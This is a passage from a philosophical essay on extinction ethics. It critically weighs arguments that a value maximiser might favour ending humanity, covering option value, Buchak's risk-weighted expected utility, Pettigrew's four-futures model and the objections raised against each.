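| Paradise with Suffering | A paradise with some suffering, possibly mild and brief | No more suffering | Negative utilitarianism |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Future suffering exceeds future happiness | Zero instead of a negative total | Traditional utilitarianism |
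| Suboptimal Earth | Could contain more well-being | New beings with a higher total | Traditional utilitarianism |
| Suboptimal Paradise | A paradise without suffering | New beings with a higher total | Traditional utilitarianism |

Knutsson concludes that arguments like these give no reason to prefer traditional to negative utilitarianism. He also thinks they are a bigger problem for the traditional theory. Killing to prevent something worse can be acceptable, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to attack others, but that justification doesn't cover killing people to make room for happier ones.

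The comparison with the vet is hard to extend to Paradise with Suffering. The animal is better off for dying, whereas the people in the paradise lose everything and are spared only a mild pain. Knutsson can deny that they lose anything, because he believes no experience is ever better than neutral, and he reports finding none in his own life that was, even at moments of great success. Few readers will find this true of their own lives. He admits that the disagreement rests on fundamental judgements and that he is unsure what more anyone could say.

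His main conclusion doesn't depend on that belief. The replacement cases show that a maximiser may have to approve of killing everyone even when the future's value is positive.

### Which premise to give up

One reply is to accept that ending the world would be right. *Pessimism about the Future* defends a similar position. In its example, an asteroid is about to destroy all sentient life on Earth and prevent any from evolving again, and only you can deflect it. The essay claims that it would be no less reasonable to think the collision good overall than to think it bad or to have no opinion. It bases this on the judgement that a single hour of torture by electric shock may be so bad that no amount of happiness, knowledge or beauty could make up for it. Some torture is practically certain if humanity survives, so a pessimist of this kind hardly needs to forecast anything else.

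An agent who will accept no risk of such an hour violates continuity, so is not a strict maximiser in the standard sense. An agent who does maximise must treat letting the asteroid hit and using the ruler's weapon alike if both leave the same outcome, though many people would find letting the asteroid hit less bad. A maximiser who accepts the conclusion about the asteroid must therefore also accept the conclusion in R. N. Smart's case.

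The essay suggests that our reluctance may be a bias towards the status quo, and offers a test. Imagine you could prevent the creation of a world that would contain billions of excruciating lives and billions of excellent ones. If you would prevent it, perhaps you should also leave the asteroid alone. But the two cases differ in more than the status quo. Nobody in the uncreated world has a life to lose or plans that death would cut short, and someone might think this justifies treating the cases differently.

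According to the essay, we also shouldn't count a principle's counter-intuitive implications against it unless we can support the intuition with a general principle. This demand is so strong that it undermines the essay's own case for pessimism, which rests on a judgement about an hour of torture, supported mainly by an invitation to consider how terrible the hour would be. If that judgement counts as evidence, so does the judgement that it would be wicked to kill everyone.

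Most philosophers who discuss the argument have instead treated it as a refutation of the theory of value. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, notes that surely only a few theorists regard human extinction as good. If a theory of value ranks an empty world above ours, it may have left something out. R. N. Smart thought negative utilitarianism left out happiness, and wondered in a footnote whether conscious experience might be so remarkable in itself that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it.

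Adding more goods to the theory may change the sign, but it does not remove the problem. Knutsson describes a theory that values beauty as well as well-being and treats courage as a virtue. Under this theory, it would be right to destroy the world and replace it with a happier and more beautiful one, provided that the destroyer acted as a courageous person would. Some replacement will be right under any theory that requires agents to produce the best outcome, so long as an outcome's value does not depend on how it came about. This suggests that premise 1 deserves at least as much suspicion as premise 2.

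Someone who rejects premise 1 can agree that an empty world would be better and still deny that anyone should bring it about. Their reason could be a moral constraint against killing or a decision rule that does not always favour the highest expected value. Some utilitarians take a milder approach, keeping maximisation as the criterion of rightness but saying that people get better results by developing firm dispositions, such as an unwillingness to kill, than by calculating case by case.

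Knutsson does not think this helps, because ending the world would still be right in the imagined case, even if a person with the best dispositions would never do it. The best dispositions may also differ from person to person, and a president or dictator might do more good by being prepared to make an exception. And if an agent should ever stop and calculate, an enormous decision seems the obvious time to do it. This last point is less convincing than the others, because a miscalculation would do the most harm when the decision is enormous and irreversible. But Knutsson is right that a decision procedure can only stop people from acting on the criterion and cannot fix the criterion itself.

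### The value of waiting

A maximiser who accepts the whole theory may still have good reason not to act on the verdict. Brauner and Grosse-Holz collected statements from three writers who give suffering very high priority, and all three consider it unclear whether reducing extinction risk is good or bad on that view. One of them, David Pearce, argues that only humans or their successors could end suffering in nature. Another, Brian Tomasik, advises negative utilitarians to focus on projects that more clearly reduce suffering. Their doubts concern premise 3, because humanity could learn more and change course only if it survives.

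Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that because we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. MacAskill added in 2014 that a surviving humanity could always decide later to let itself die out or become much smaller.

Suppose the future has a 40% chance of being worth +100 and a 60% chance of being worth −100. Its expected value is 40 − 60 = −20, so a maximiser would prefer extinction at 0. This assumes that a bad future, once it has begun, will run its full course. Now let *c* be the probability that people in a bad future recognise it and avert it, and suppose that an averted future is worth 0. Then

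Value of survival = 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × (1 − *c*) × 100 = −20 + 60*c*

If *c* is 20%, survival is worth −8. At one third it is worth 0, and at 50% it is worth +10. An agent who thinks the future will probably be bad may therefore still have reason to protect it.

The threshold of one third depends on what happens when people avert a bad future. If they turn it into a good one worth +100, survival is worth −20 + 120*c*, and *c* only has to exceed one sixth. If they notice the problem late, after 20 units of harm, survival is worth −20 + 48*c*, and *c* has to exceed about 42%. The threshold also rises if the bad future is worse. If it is worth −200, survival is worth −80 + 120*c*, and *c* has to exceed two thirds.

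People who are able to stop a bad future may also stop a good one by mistake. If *m* is the probability that they do so when the future is good, the cost is 0.4 × 100 × *m*, and the full expression becomes

Value of survival = −20 + 60*c* − 40*m*

If *m* is 10%, *c* has to exceed 40%, and if *m* is 50%, *c* has to exceed two thirds. If our descendants had the power to stop but could not tell good futures from bad ones, *c* and *m* would be equal, and survival would be worth −20 + 20*c*, which is never above zero. Waiting is worthwhile only if they can tell the two apart better than we can.

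Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that option value is not a separate kind of value, because a perfect calculation of the future's expected value would already include everything that later people might learn and do. So an agent who calculates −20 and then adds 60*c* for the value of waiting must make sure that the −20 did not already allow for people changing course. If the −20 left this out, the omission is a mistake in the calculation rather than a reason to depart from maximisation.

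### Why bad worlds may be unable to stop

Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, accepts that two of the usual conditions for a high option value are met, since we are very uncertain whether civilisation will be a good thing and losing it would be more or less irreversible. But an option is also worth little unless someone will be able to use it. Rozendal therefore asks whether a future humanity would be both able and motivated to change course. Only such a humanity could exercise the option, but it would also be wise, powerful and well coordinated, so its future would probably be good anyway.

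Brauner and Grosse-Holz reached the same conclusion earlier. They argue that to decide better than we could whether to settle space, later people would need better values, a better understanding of what settlement would be like, and enough unselfishness and coordination to act on their judgement. They think later people will probably surpass us in understanding and coordination, and in a considerable fraction of futures might also have better values and be less selfish. But partial progress would not be enough, because people would hold back only if they did well enough on every count. Even if most people resist strong economic incentives to settle space, a single group that goes anyway removes the option of not settling. Most of the expected harm comes from futures whose rulers are indifferent or malicious, and those rulers would make a worse decision than we would.

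An agent could easily overlook this when applying the formula. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, 40 good and 60 bad. Wise decision-makers are in charge in all of the good futures but in only 6 of the bad ones, and they recognise and avert a bad future 80% of the time. Because wise people are in charge in 46% of all futures, an agent might hastily set *c* at 0.46 × 0.8, or about 37%, which is above the threshold and makes survival worth about +2. But *c* concerns only the bad futures, so the correct figure is (6 ÷ 60) × 0.8 = 8%, which makes survival worth −15.2.

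Brauner and Grosse-Holz give an example with invented numbers. In it, they are unsure whether careful reflection would lead them to a view focused on preventing suffering or to a balanced one, and whether good or indifferent actors will control the future. They treat all four combinations as equally likely.

| | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---|---|
| View focused on suffering | −100 | −10 |
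| Balanced view | −5 | +100 |

The average is −3.75. If good actors discover that the view focused on suffering is correct, they will refrain from settling space, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The −100 does not change, because indifferent actors will not refrain for moral reasons. In a separate model, where the 90% confidence interval for the future's value ran from −0.9 to +0.9, the estimated option value was 0.07. The inputs to that model are guesses, so the figure mainly shows that the effect seems modest even to people who take it seriously.

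They also say the option is worth more when the agent's doubts are moral and it trusts the people who will come later. In the earlier example of uncertainty about the weight of suffering, an agent was 80% confident in a view on which a bundle of happiness and suffering was worth +3, and 20% confident in a view on which it was worth −16, for an expected value of −0.8. Suppose later people will settle the moral question and will prevent the whole bundle if the second view is correct. The expected value is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = +2.4. Even if they have only a 30% chance of discovering and acting on the truth of the second view, the expected value is −0.8 + 0.3 × 3.2 = +0.16.

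The objection to the argument for waiting is strong when an agent expects a bad future because it fears callous or incompetent rulers. It is much weaker when the agent expects decent rulers but does not know how much suffering should count, so it does not refute the argument in general.

Rozendal has a further doubt that applies to this second kind of agent. Every known theory of how to value populations of different sizes has implications that many ethicists find unacceptable, and he does not expect ethicists to agree soon. Waiting is not neutral, because doing nothing is attractive if extinction would be good and the risk of it is substantial, but terrible if extinction would be a tragedy.

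### Reflection before irreversible choices

Defenders of the option value argument can reply that they want a period of collective reflection, often called the long reflection, and never expected wisdom to follow automatically from survival. During that period, humanity would work out what it values before doing anything it cannot undo, such as settling distant parts of space. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a forum post that sides with Rozendal, quotes Anthony DiGiovanni explaining that civilisations separated by astronomical distances might be unable to coordinate on any moral priority. If so, the reflection has to happen before humanity settles those distant regions.

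The post also quotes Lukas Gloor, who calls the simple form of the argument naive. If modest and philosophically careful altruists end up in control, he says, most bad futures have already been averted. He worries more about irreversible events that happen before anyone has reflected. Gloor still gives option value some weight. Some risk of terrible outcomes would remain even after a long reflection, and our descendants may discover considerations that change what we should fear. He thinks these points make preventing extinction quite a bit more important, but not overwhelmingly so.

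Reflection might also end badly. One commenter on the post observes that keeping options open appeals most when the options are one's own, and that humanity is a very different agent from any one person. After long thought, people might still endorse harsh retribution, or risk immense suffering for the sake of immense happiness. In terms of the formula, they would recognise a future that the commenter considers bad and decide to keep it. Another commenter notes that keeping options open can have negative value, because one of those options is losing control.

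That last remark shows a weakness in the appeal to irreversibility. Extinction is permanent, but a stable tyranny might be too, as might a civilisation that has spread cruelty across many star systems. A maximiser who prefers survival only because extinction cannot be undone ignores the possible permanence of these outcomes. The case for reflection is better because it is a reason to delay both kinds of irreversible step. But it does not show that we will get the delay, and the objections of Rozendal and Gloor give some reason to doubt it.

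The case for reflection is therefore more useful as advice about what to work on than as a reason for confidence. In the worked example, raising *c* from 0 to 10% improves the future by 6 units if humanity survives. An agent can try to raise *c* through better institutions, wider moral concern, or safeguards against unaccountable rulers. The forum post also recommends putting some effort into improving the futures in which humanity survives, and does not recommend making extinction more likely.

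For an agent with ordinary powers, such work may well have a higher expected value than either giving up or working against survival, in which case strict maximisation would recommend it. But if R. N. Smart's ruler can raise *c* to at most 10%, survival is worth −14 and using the weapon still scores 0, so a ruler who refuses to use it needs a reason other than expected value.

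## Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

A cautious person, who gives the worst possibilities more weight than an ordinary expected value calculation does, might refuse to gamble with humanity at all. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of rational choice, risk-weighted expected utility, allows this extra weight. But when philosophers apply the theory to the far future, caution can count against survival, because a long and miserable future is worse than extinction.

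This kind of caution applies to bad outcomes whose probabilities the agent knows, so it differs from aversion to unknown probabilities and from reluctance to cause harm oneself.

### The Allais preferences

The usual argument for such a theory starts with the choices Maurice Allais devised. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, presents them as four gambles on a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

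| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A, presumably because B makes them millionaires for certain. They also tend to prefer C to D, since both will probably pay nothing and C has the bigger prize. No assignment of utilities to the prizes fits both preferences. Independence requires the agent to ignore tickets 1 to 89, on which A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so an agent who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C.

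One response is that the table leaves out regret. A person who picks A and wins nothing may feel worse than one who picks C and wins nothing, because only the first gave up a sure million. If regret is part of the outcome, the preferences no longer conflict with expected utility theory. Buchak instead keeps the outcomes as the table describes them and changes the decision rule to allow the preferences.

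### How the rule works

Risk-weighted expected utility builds up the value of an option from its worst outcome. The agent is certain to do at least that well. To this it adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function R of the probability of doing at least that much better. For an option with three outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, and with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃:

REU = u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

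R turns each probability into a weight, rising continuously from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If R(*x*) = *x*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If R(*x*) = *x*², an improvement with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of only 0.25. If R(*x*) = *x*ⁿ, the agent is risk-averse when *n* is above 1, and a larger *n* makes it more so.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the rule with a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, which gives it the higher expected value, at 50. Under Buchak's rule the first is worth 49 and the second 0 + R(0.5) × 100, so she takes the sure option if R(0.5) is below 0.49. With R(*x*) = *x*ⁿ, this happens for any *n* above about 1.03.

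The birdwatcher values the hundredth species in full, and her caution comes entirely from R. The earlier agent, by contrast, avoided a negative verdict by counting a loss of 100 as if it were 50. Pettigrew argues that consequentialists can use the rule in the same way. Their theory ranks outcomes but does not settle how to choose between uncertain prospects, so someone who measures value by total welfare can still be averse to risk.

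The rule also allows the Allais preferences. Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2, and let R(*x*) = *x*². Gamble B is worth 1, and A is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901. Gamble C is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, and D is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. The agent therefore prefers B to A and C to D.

Because these preferences break independence, they expose the agent to a money pump. Suppose the organiser promises the agent $1 million if the ticket is between 1 and 89. Otherwise, the agent may choose between a sure $1 million and a ten in eleven chance of $5 million. Before the draw, the agent plans to take the sure million, since that makes the whole plan equivalent to gamble B. But once it learns that the ticket is above 89, it changes its mind, because the risky prize is now worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. An agent that foresees this will pay a small fee in advance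 to remove the later choice. It ends up with $1 million minus the fee, though it could have had the full million by keeping to its plan.

In the earlier example of a future worth either +100 or −100, survival has a risk-weighted value of −100 + 200 × R(*p*), where *p* is the probability of the good future. With R(*x*) = *x*², this is positive only if *p* is above about 71%, whereas the expected value is positive if *p* is above 50%. At 55%, the risk-weighted value is −39.5, although the expected value is +10.

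The rule also offers little help to an agent that wants to keep trying when the expected value is negative. With R(*x*) = *x*², the earlier attempt with a 30% chance of +100 and a 40% chance of −100 scores −55, which is below its expected value of −10. If the alternative is a certain 0, only a risk-seeking agent can prefer an option with a negative expected value. For example, with R(*x*) = √*x* and a 45% chance of the good future, survival scores about +34. Such an agent is not cautious, because it gives extra weight to the best outcomes rather than the worst.

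### Pettigrew's four futures

Pettigrew applies the rule to a simple model of humanity's prospects. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. In the best future, ten billion people are alive at any time for a billion years, which gives 10¹⁹ units. He assumes the worst future is as bad as the best is good, but 100 times less likely.

| Future | Value | Probability if the agent does nothing |
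|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The agent has money to give away and three options. It can do nothing, or it can donate to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation would raise it by the same amount. Either donation would change the probabilities of the other three futures in proportion to their current values, so lowering the probability of extinction also makes the long miserable future slightly more likely.

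This side effect matters little to a maximiser of expected value. A donation to the Happy Future Fund raises the probability of the best future by about 10⁻¹⁰, which adds about a billion units of expected value. It also raises the probability of the worst future by about 10⁻¹², which subtracts about ten million units. The maximiser therefore ranks preventing extinction first, doing nothing second and hastening extinction last.

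Enough risk aversion reverses this order. Pettigrew's own example has *n* at 1.5, but the reversal begins a little earlier. If R(*x*) = *x*ⁿ, and after removing a factor common to all the terms, preventing extinction beats doing nothing when

10¹⁹⁻⁵ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ × 10¹¹ > 10¹²

This first-order approximation is very accurate for changes this small. The first term is the benefit of making the long happy future more likely, and it shrinks quickly as *n* grows. The second is the benefit of making the middling futures more likely. The right-hand side is the harm of making the long miserable future more likely. The two sides are equal when *n* is about 1.41. An agent with that attitude to risk would be indifferent between a sure 38 units and an even chance of 100 or 0.

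| *n* | Sure amount equal to an even chance of 100 or 0 | Risk-weighted value added by the Happy Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | +1,001 million |
| 1.2 | 43.5 | +110 million |
| 1.4 | 37.9 | +1.4 million |
| 1.5 | 35.4 | −9 million |
| 2 | 25 | −18 million |

With *n* at 1.5, the long happy future receives a weight of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, roughly 1/300 of its probability. The long miserable future receives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is more than its probability. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one but receives about a fifth as much weight.

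Pettigrew presents this as a challenge to longtermism and does not advise anyone to act on it. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's theory of value or with consequentialism, but he is agnostic. He hopes the paper will not change the direction of anyone's philanthropy.

Caution can also favour preventing extinction. Pettigrew's *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022) reports that Buchak has used the same theory to argue that averting extinction should come before improving the health of people alive today. The conclusions probably differ because the arguments consider different worst outcomes. If we remove the long miserable future from Pettigrew's model, extinction becomes the worst outcome, and the Happy Future Fund moves probability from it to better ones. Donating then stochastically dominates doing nothing, so every version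 of Buchak's rule favours it, however cautious the agent. If we put the miserable future back with any nonzero probability, neither option dominates.

### What the reversal depends on

Pettigrew tests the reversal by changing his assumptions. With *n* at 1.5 or more, it holds whatever the probability of extinction, and under large changes in how much a donation can shift that probability. Counting animals and artificial minds does not favour survival either, because they add to both the misery of the worst future and the happiness of the best.

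Counting goods other than pleasure can put preventing extinction first again. Art and science might make the long happy future better, while their absence might not make the miserable one worse. Pettigrew estimates that with *n* at 1.5, these goods would have to make the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable to restore that ranking (the approximation above gives about 2.9). With *n* at 1.6, even making it 8 times as valuable is not enough.

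Another objection is that the existence of moral agents is good in itself, which would improve even the miserable future. Pettigrew replies that we value such beings for what they could do, and in the miserable future they never do it. He responds similarly to the arguments that people want humanity to continue and that we owe this to past generations. He says that what people want is for humanity to continue in a way that is good on the whole.

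The result is less stable if the charities also spend money on improving any surviving future. At *n* = 1.5, preventing extinction is soon ranked first again, even though Pettigrew lets the Quiet End Foundation make the same improvements. At *n* = 1.7, hastening extinction stays ahead until the happy future has become nearly ten times as likely relative to the miserable one.

Pettigrew tests only functions of the form *x*ⁿ, which understates how much the shape of R matters. An agent with R(*x*) = 0.4*x* + 0.6*x*² values an even chance of 100 or 0 at 35, almost the same as an agent with *n* at 1.5. But the long happy future now has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ and the miserable one about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, so preventing extinction still ranks first by a wide margin. The two agents make nearly the same choice at the nature reserve but disagree about extinction, because they treat a 1 in 100,000 chance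 very differently. Few people have firm intuitions about chances that small, so it is hard to say which agent better represents ordinary caution.

The probability of the miserable future matters just as much. If it is 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the reversal requires *n* to be about 1.94, which means accepting a sure 26 units in place of an even chance of 100 or 0. If it is 1 in a billion, no realistic level of risk aversion reverses the order, because the benefit of making the middling futures more likely outweighs the added risk of misery. Nobody has evidence to determine whether the probability is 1 in 10 million or 1 in a billion.

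Pettigrew has therefore shown that a moderately cautious agent can reach this verdict even on assumptions much more optimistic than Schopenhauer's, but not that most cautious people must accept it.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

The argument so far applies only to people who are themselves risk-averse, but Pettigrew's second argument extends it to everyone. In his example, eight hikers are roped together, and their leader must decide, without time to consult them, whether to climb a dangerous section where her fall would drag the whole group down. All eight agree on the probabilities, and on how good reaching the summit and how bad an injury would be. Because their attitudes to risk differ, five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, even though the majority would go on. If he is right, a person who makes a risky choice for others should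 give extra weight to the more cautious among them.

Buchak had already defended a stronger rule in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). Under her Risk Principle, we should use another person's own attitude to risk when we know it, and otherwise assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". Mogensen reports her suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. R(0.5) is then one sixth, so an even chance of 100 or 0 is worth about 17. Pettigrew's reversal begins when that chance is worth 38, which is well within the limit. Because we know little about future people's attitudes to risk, Buchak concludes that we should be very cautious in choices that mainly affect them.

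Pettigrew thinks the Risk Principle goes too far. It would forbid us to take a risk on an acquaintance's behalf if there were a one in a million chance that they would refuse it. He thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens are too cautious to want them. He also limits the principle to choices that could harm someone. If one holiday destination is certain to be very good and another will be either good or wonderful, a traveller does nothing wrong by picking the second for a cautious friend.

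His revised principle combines the attitudes to risk of everyone affected and gives extra weight to the cautious ones. Experiments suggest that most people are risk-averse, and he expects future generations to be risk-averse too. So even a risk-neutral donor might have to choose as a risk-averse person would.

Pettigrew suggests, as an illustration, combining people's attitudes to risk by taking a weighted average of their risk functions. In his own model, this supports the second argument only if risk-neutral people count for almost nothing. Averaging the functions amounts to averaging the values that people give each option. A risk-neutral person values the donation to the Happy Future Fund at about +1,001 million, and a person with *n* at 2 values it at about −18 million. If everyone else has *n* at 2, the average is negative only when the risk-neutral people have less than about 1.8%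 of the total weight. Giving them so little weight comes close to ignoring them, which is what Pettigrew criticises in Buchak's principle. Another method might produce the result he wants, but he leaves the choice of method open.

### Objections to deferring to other people's caution

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that we should take other people's attitudes to risk into account unless we are their elected representatives or legal proxies. If such an attitude is just someone's personal judgement about how to pursue their goals, we learn little from it about what is good for them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that trouble arises if the attitude does reflect what is good for the person. Their example involves two people, Ann and Bob, who both have Allais-type preferences.

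| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: Ann gets | small benefit | small benefit | small benefit |
| First policy: Bob gets | large benefit | nothing | nothing |
| Second policy: Ann gets | large benefit | nothing | small benefit |
| Second policy: Bob gets | small benefit | small benefit | nothing |

Ann prefers the first policy because it guarantees her a benefit. Bob prefers it too, because he would rather have a 1% chance of the large benefit than a 2% chance of the small one. If their preferences reflect their interests, the first policy is better for both of them. Yet in every column the two policies produce the same benefits and differ only in who gets which one. An impartial policymaker should therefore be indifferent between them, and could hardly justify making a third person even slightly worse off to bring about the first.

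Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that preferences about risk probably do not reflect people's interests, though they admit that one could give up a different assumption instead. They also offer another explanation of why the hikers' leader should turn back, which is that she has a duty not to expose people to serious risks of harm without their consent. Such a duty would explain why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who agrees to it, even if the doctor does not know the patient's attitude to risk, and why nobody objects to a raffle ticket as a present. They do not claim that the duty exists, only that it fits common intuitions better than extra weight for the cautious does. That seems right about the hikers, whose case is striking because one person's fall would injure seven others who had no say.

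Mogensen raises a different problem, which depends on how we apply Buchak's rule to a group. We can add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and apply the rule to the totals, as Pettigrew does, or we can work out an option's risk-weighted value for each person and add those values up. Only the second method seems to respect people's attitudes to risk, because it is based on what each person would accept for themselves. But in a case built like Ann and Bob's, it ranks one policy above another even though both produce the same total welfare whatever happens. Anyone who uses it therefore cares about something besides how good the outcomes are, so Mogensen concludes that it is incompatible with consequentialism.

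Pettigrew gives an example in which the first method overrides what everyone wants. One option gives a risk-neutral person an even chance of +12 or −8 and leaves a risk-averse person at 0. The other gives the gamble to the risk-averse person and a sure 1 to the risk-neutral person. If the risk-averse person has *n* at 1.4, the gamble is worth about −0.42 to them, so both people prefer the first option. But the method selects the second option because its total is higher however the coin lands, at 13 instead of 12 or −7 instead of −8. Pettigrew replies that maximising expected total welfare would also override the two people. This is a fair defence of the first method as a rule for producing good outcomes, but it does not show that the method respects anyone's attitude to risk, which was the reason for turning to the hikers.

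Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, makes a related objection to Buchak's theory of distributive justice, which gives more weight to the interests of the worse off. He argues that her way of deriving it leads to choices that violate the unanimous preferences of rational people, and to others that guarantee a worse distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects two of the assumptions she bases the theory on. Both disputes concern the step from a person's attitude to their own risks to a rule for society, and Pettigrew's second argument depends on a similar step.

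### People who may never exist

Adding up individual risk-weighted values works only if the same people exist whatever happens. In Pettigrew's model, nearly everyone in the long futures will exist only if humanity survives, and the happy future and the miserable one will contain different people. Mogensen points out that it makes no sense to ask for the risk-weighted expected welfare of someone who exists in only some outcomes. The method that respects people's attitudes to risk therefore cannot evaluate the choice between survival and extinction. Mogensen thinks respect for those attitudes does not support the other method, which can evaluate that choice.

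Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reach a similar conclusion from the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect who will exist as well as how well off people will be. They imagine someone who can have a child now or ten years later. A child born now is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and would grow up risk-averse. A child born later would be a different person, certain to have a satisfactory life, and would grow up risk-seeking. Whatever the parent does turns out to be wrong, because the first child's attitude to risk implies that the parent should have waited, while the second child's implies that the parent should have taken the gamble.

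A possible solution is to judge each choice by the attitudes to risk of the people who would exist if the agent made it. But suppose a parent is deciding where to raise a child, who would grow up risk-averse in the suburbs and risk-seeking in the city. In the city the child has an even chance of a life worth +100 or −100, and in the suburbs each outcome is better by 1 unit. If R(*x*) = *x*² for a suburban child and √*x* for a city child, the suburb scores −49 and the city about +41. Under this proposal the parent must therefore choose the city, although each possible life there is slightly worse.

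Pettigrew anticipates part of this difficulty. He says that if every population that might exist would reject a risk, we should reject it too, even if we do not know which population will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this condition is unlikely to hold. Even if every possible population is risk-averse, some may be more risk-averse than others, and the same puzzles arise again.

### Reducing the risk of misery directly

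An agent that especially fears a long miserable future can also try to prevent it without ending humanity. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention work against permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty. They argue that, whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to move a given amount of probability from misery to the happy or middling futures than to extinction.

In Pettigrew's own model, a donation to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about 1 in a trillion, which is a hundred-thousandth of that future's small probability. Suppose another charity achieves the same reduction by turning miserable futures into middling ones. Donating to it gives the same chance of avoiding the worst outcome as donating to the Quiet End Foundation, and a higher chance of each of the two best outcomes. It therefore stochastically dominates donating to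 the Foundation, so no increase in risk aversion can favour the Foundation.

One could reply that threats such as tyranny can always return, so only extinction gives lasting protection. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that people would not end humanity voluntarily, and that attempts to cause extinction by other means would probably make a miserable future more likely. The imaginary foundation works painlessly and never makes things worse for survivors, but a real attempt would not have these features. This is a strong practical objection, and it applies to anyone who worries about misery, whether or not they are risk-averse. It fails in a case like R. N. Smart's, where the ruler's weapon is certain to work and the ruler can do little to improve the future.

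Risk aversion can also weaken the case for waiting. In another of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, civilisation on two inhabited planets has a 70% chance of flourishing on both, and otherwise becomes a dystopia on both. A flourishing planet is worth +100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With R(*x*) = *x*², the gamble on one planet scores −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so the agent would prefer either planet, considered on its own, to be empty. Humanity can die out now, or it can wait for a 50% chance of becoming able to prevent civilisation on the other planet as well, and then die out in either case.

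If humanity dies out now, there is a 70% chance of +100 and a 30% chance of −100, which scores −2. If it waits, there is a 35% chance of +100, a 50% chance of 0 and a 15% chance of −100, which scores −100 + 0.85² × 100 + 0.35² × 100 = −15.5. Waiting scores worse under the rule, even though it can only give the agent the chance to avoid a gamble it dislikes, because adding the middle outcome reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst.

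An agent that follows Buchak's rule therefore cannot assume, as a maximiser can, that option value will count in favour of survival. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good reason to reject the rule. The result is at least awkward for someone who adopted the rule out of caution, since keeping options open is normally cautious.

### The argument from repeated choices

Zhao tries to persuade even risk-averse people to maximise expected moral value. In one of his examples, an outbreak has infected 1,000 people. One response has an even chance of saving everyone or no one, and the other is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the second. But if health agencies faced 100 such outbreaks with independent results, always choosing the risky response would have about a 97% chance of saving more people in total.

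The same effect appears under Buchak's rule. Suppose an agent with R(*x*) = *x*² is offered a bet on a fair coin that wins 200 units or loses 100. One bet scores −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the agent refuses it. Two independent bets together score −12.5. Three bets score about +9, so the agent accepts the set even though it would refuse each bet alone. As the number of bets grows, a bad overall result becomes less likely.

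To apply this to a single decision, Zhao needs a principle that connects what an agent does now with the series it prefers. He defends resolute choice, on which an agent adopts the best long-term plan and keeps to it even when a particular step looks unattractive. In his version for groups, everyone follows the rule that would produce the best prospects if they all followed it. On either version, all but the most risk-averse people should normally act as if they were risk-neutral. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can Risk Aversion Survive the Long Run?*, describes the wider challenge behind such arguments, which is that if theories that allow risk aversion have almost the same practical implications as risk-neutral ones, the simpler, risk-neutral theory seems preferable.

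Buchak's defenders may find it hard to reject resolute choice, the view that a rational agent keeps to its plan. The agent in the money pump lost its fee because it expected to abandon its plan after the draw, and resolute choice is the natural way to protect it. Unless this defence works, agents with Allais preferences remain open to exploitation, but if it does work, Zhao can use it too.

But the argument requires independent risks. If one coin toss decides all three bets, the agent either wins 600 or loses 300, and the set scores −300 + 0.25 × 900 = −75, three times as bad as a single bet. Zhao also concedes an exception for a decision whose stakes far outweigh all the others. Both problems apply to humanity's survival. Thousands of donors might each make extinction slightly less likely, but all their donations depend on the same history, which will turn out well or badly for everyone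 at once. And no other decision has large enough stakes to balance a bad result. A person could therefore accept Zhao's argument in medicine and ordinary charity and still be risk-averse about the long-term future.

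## Choosing when the probabilities leave the sign undetermined

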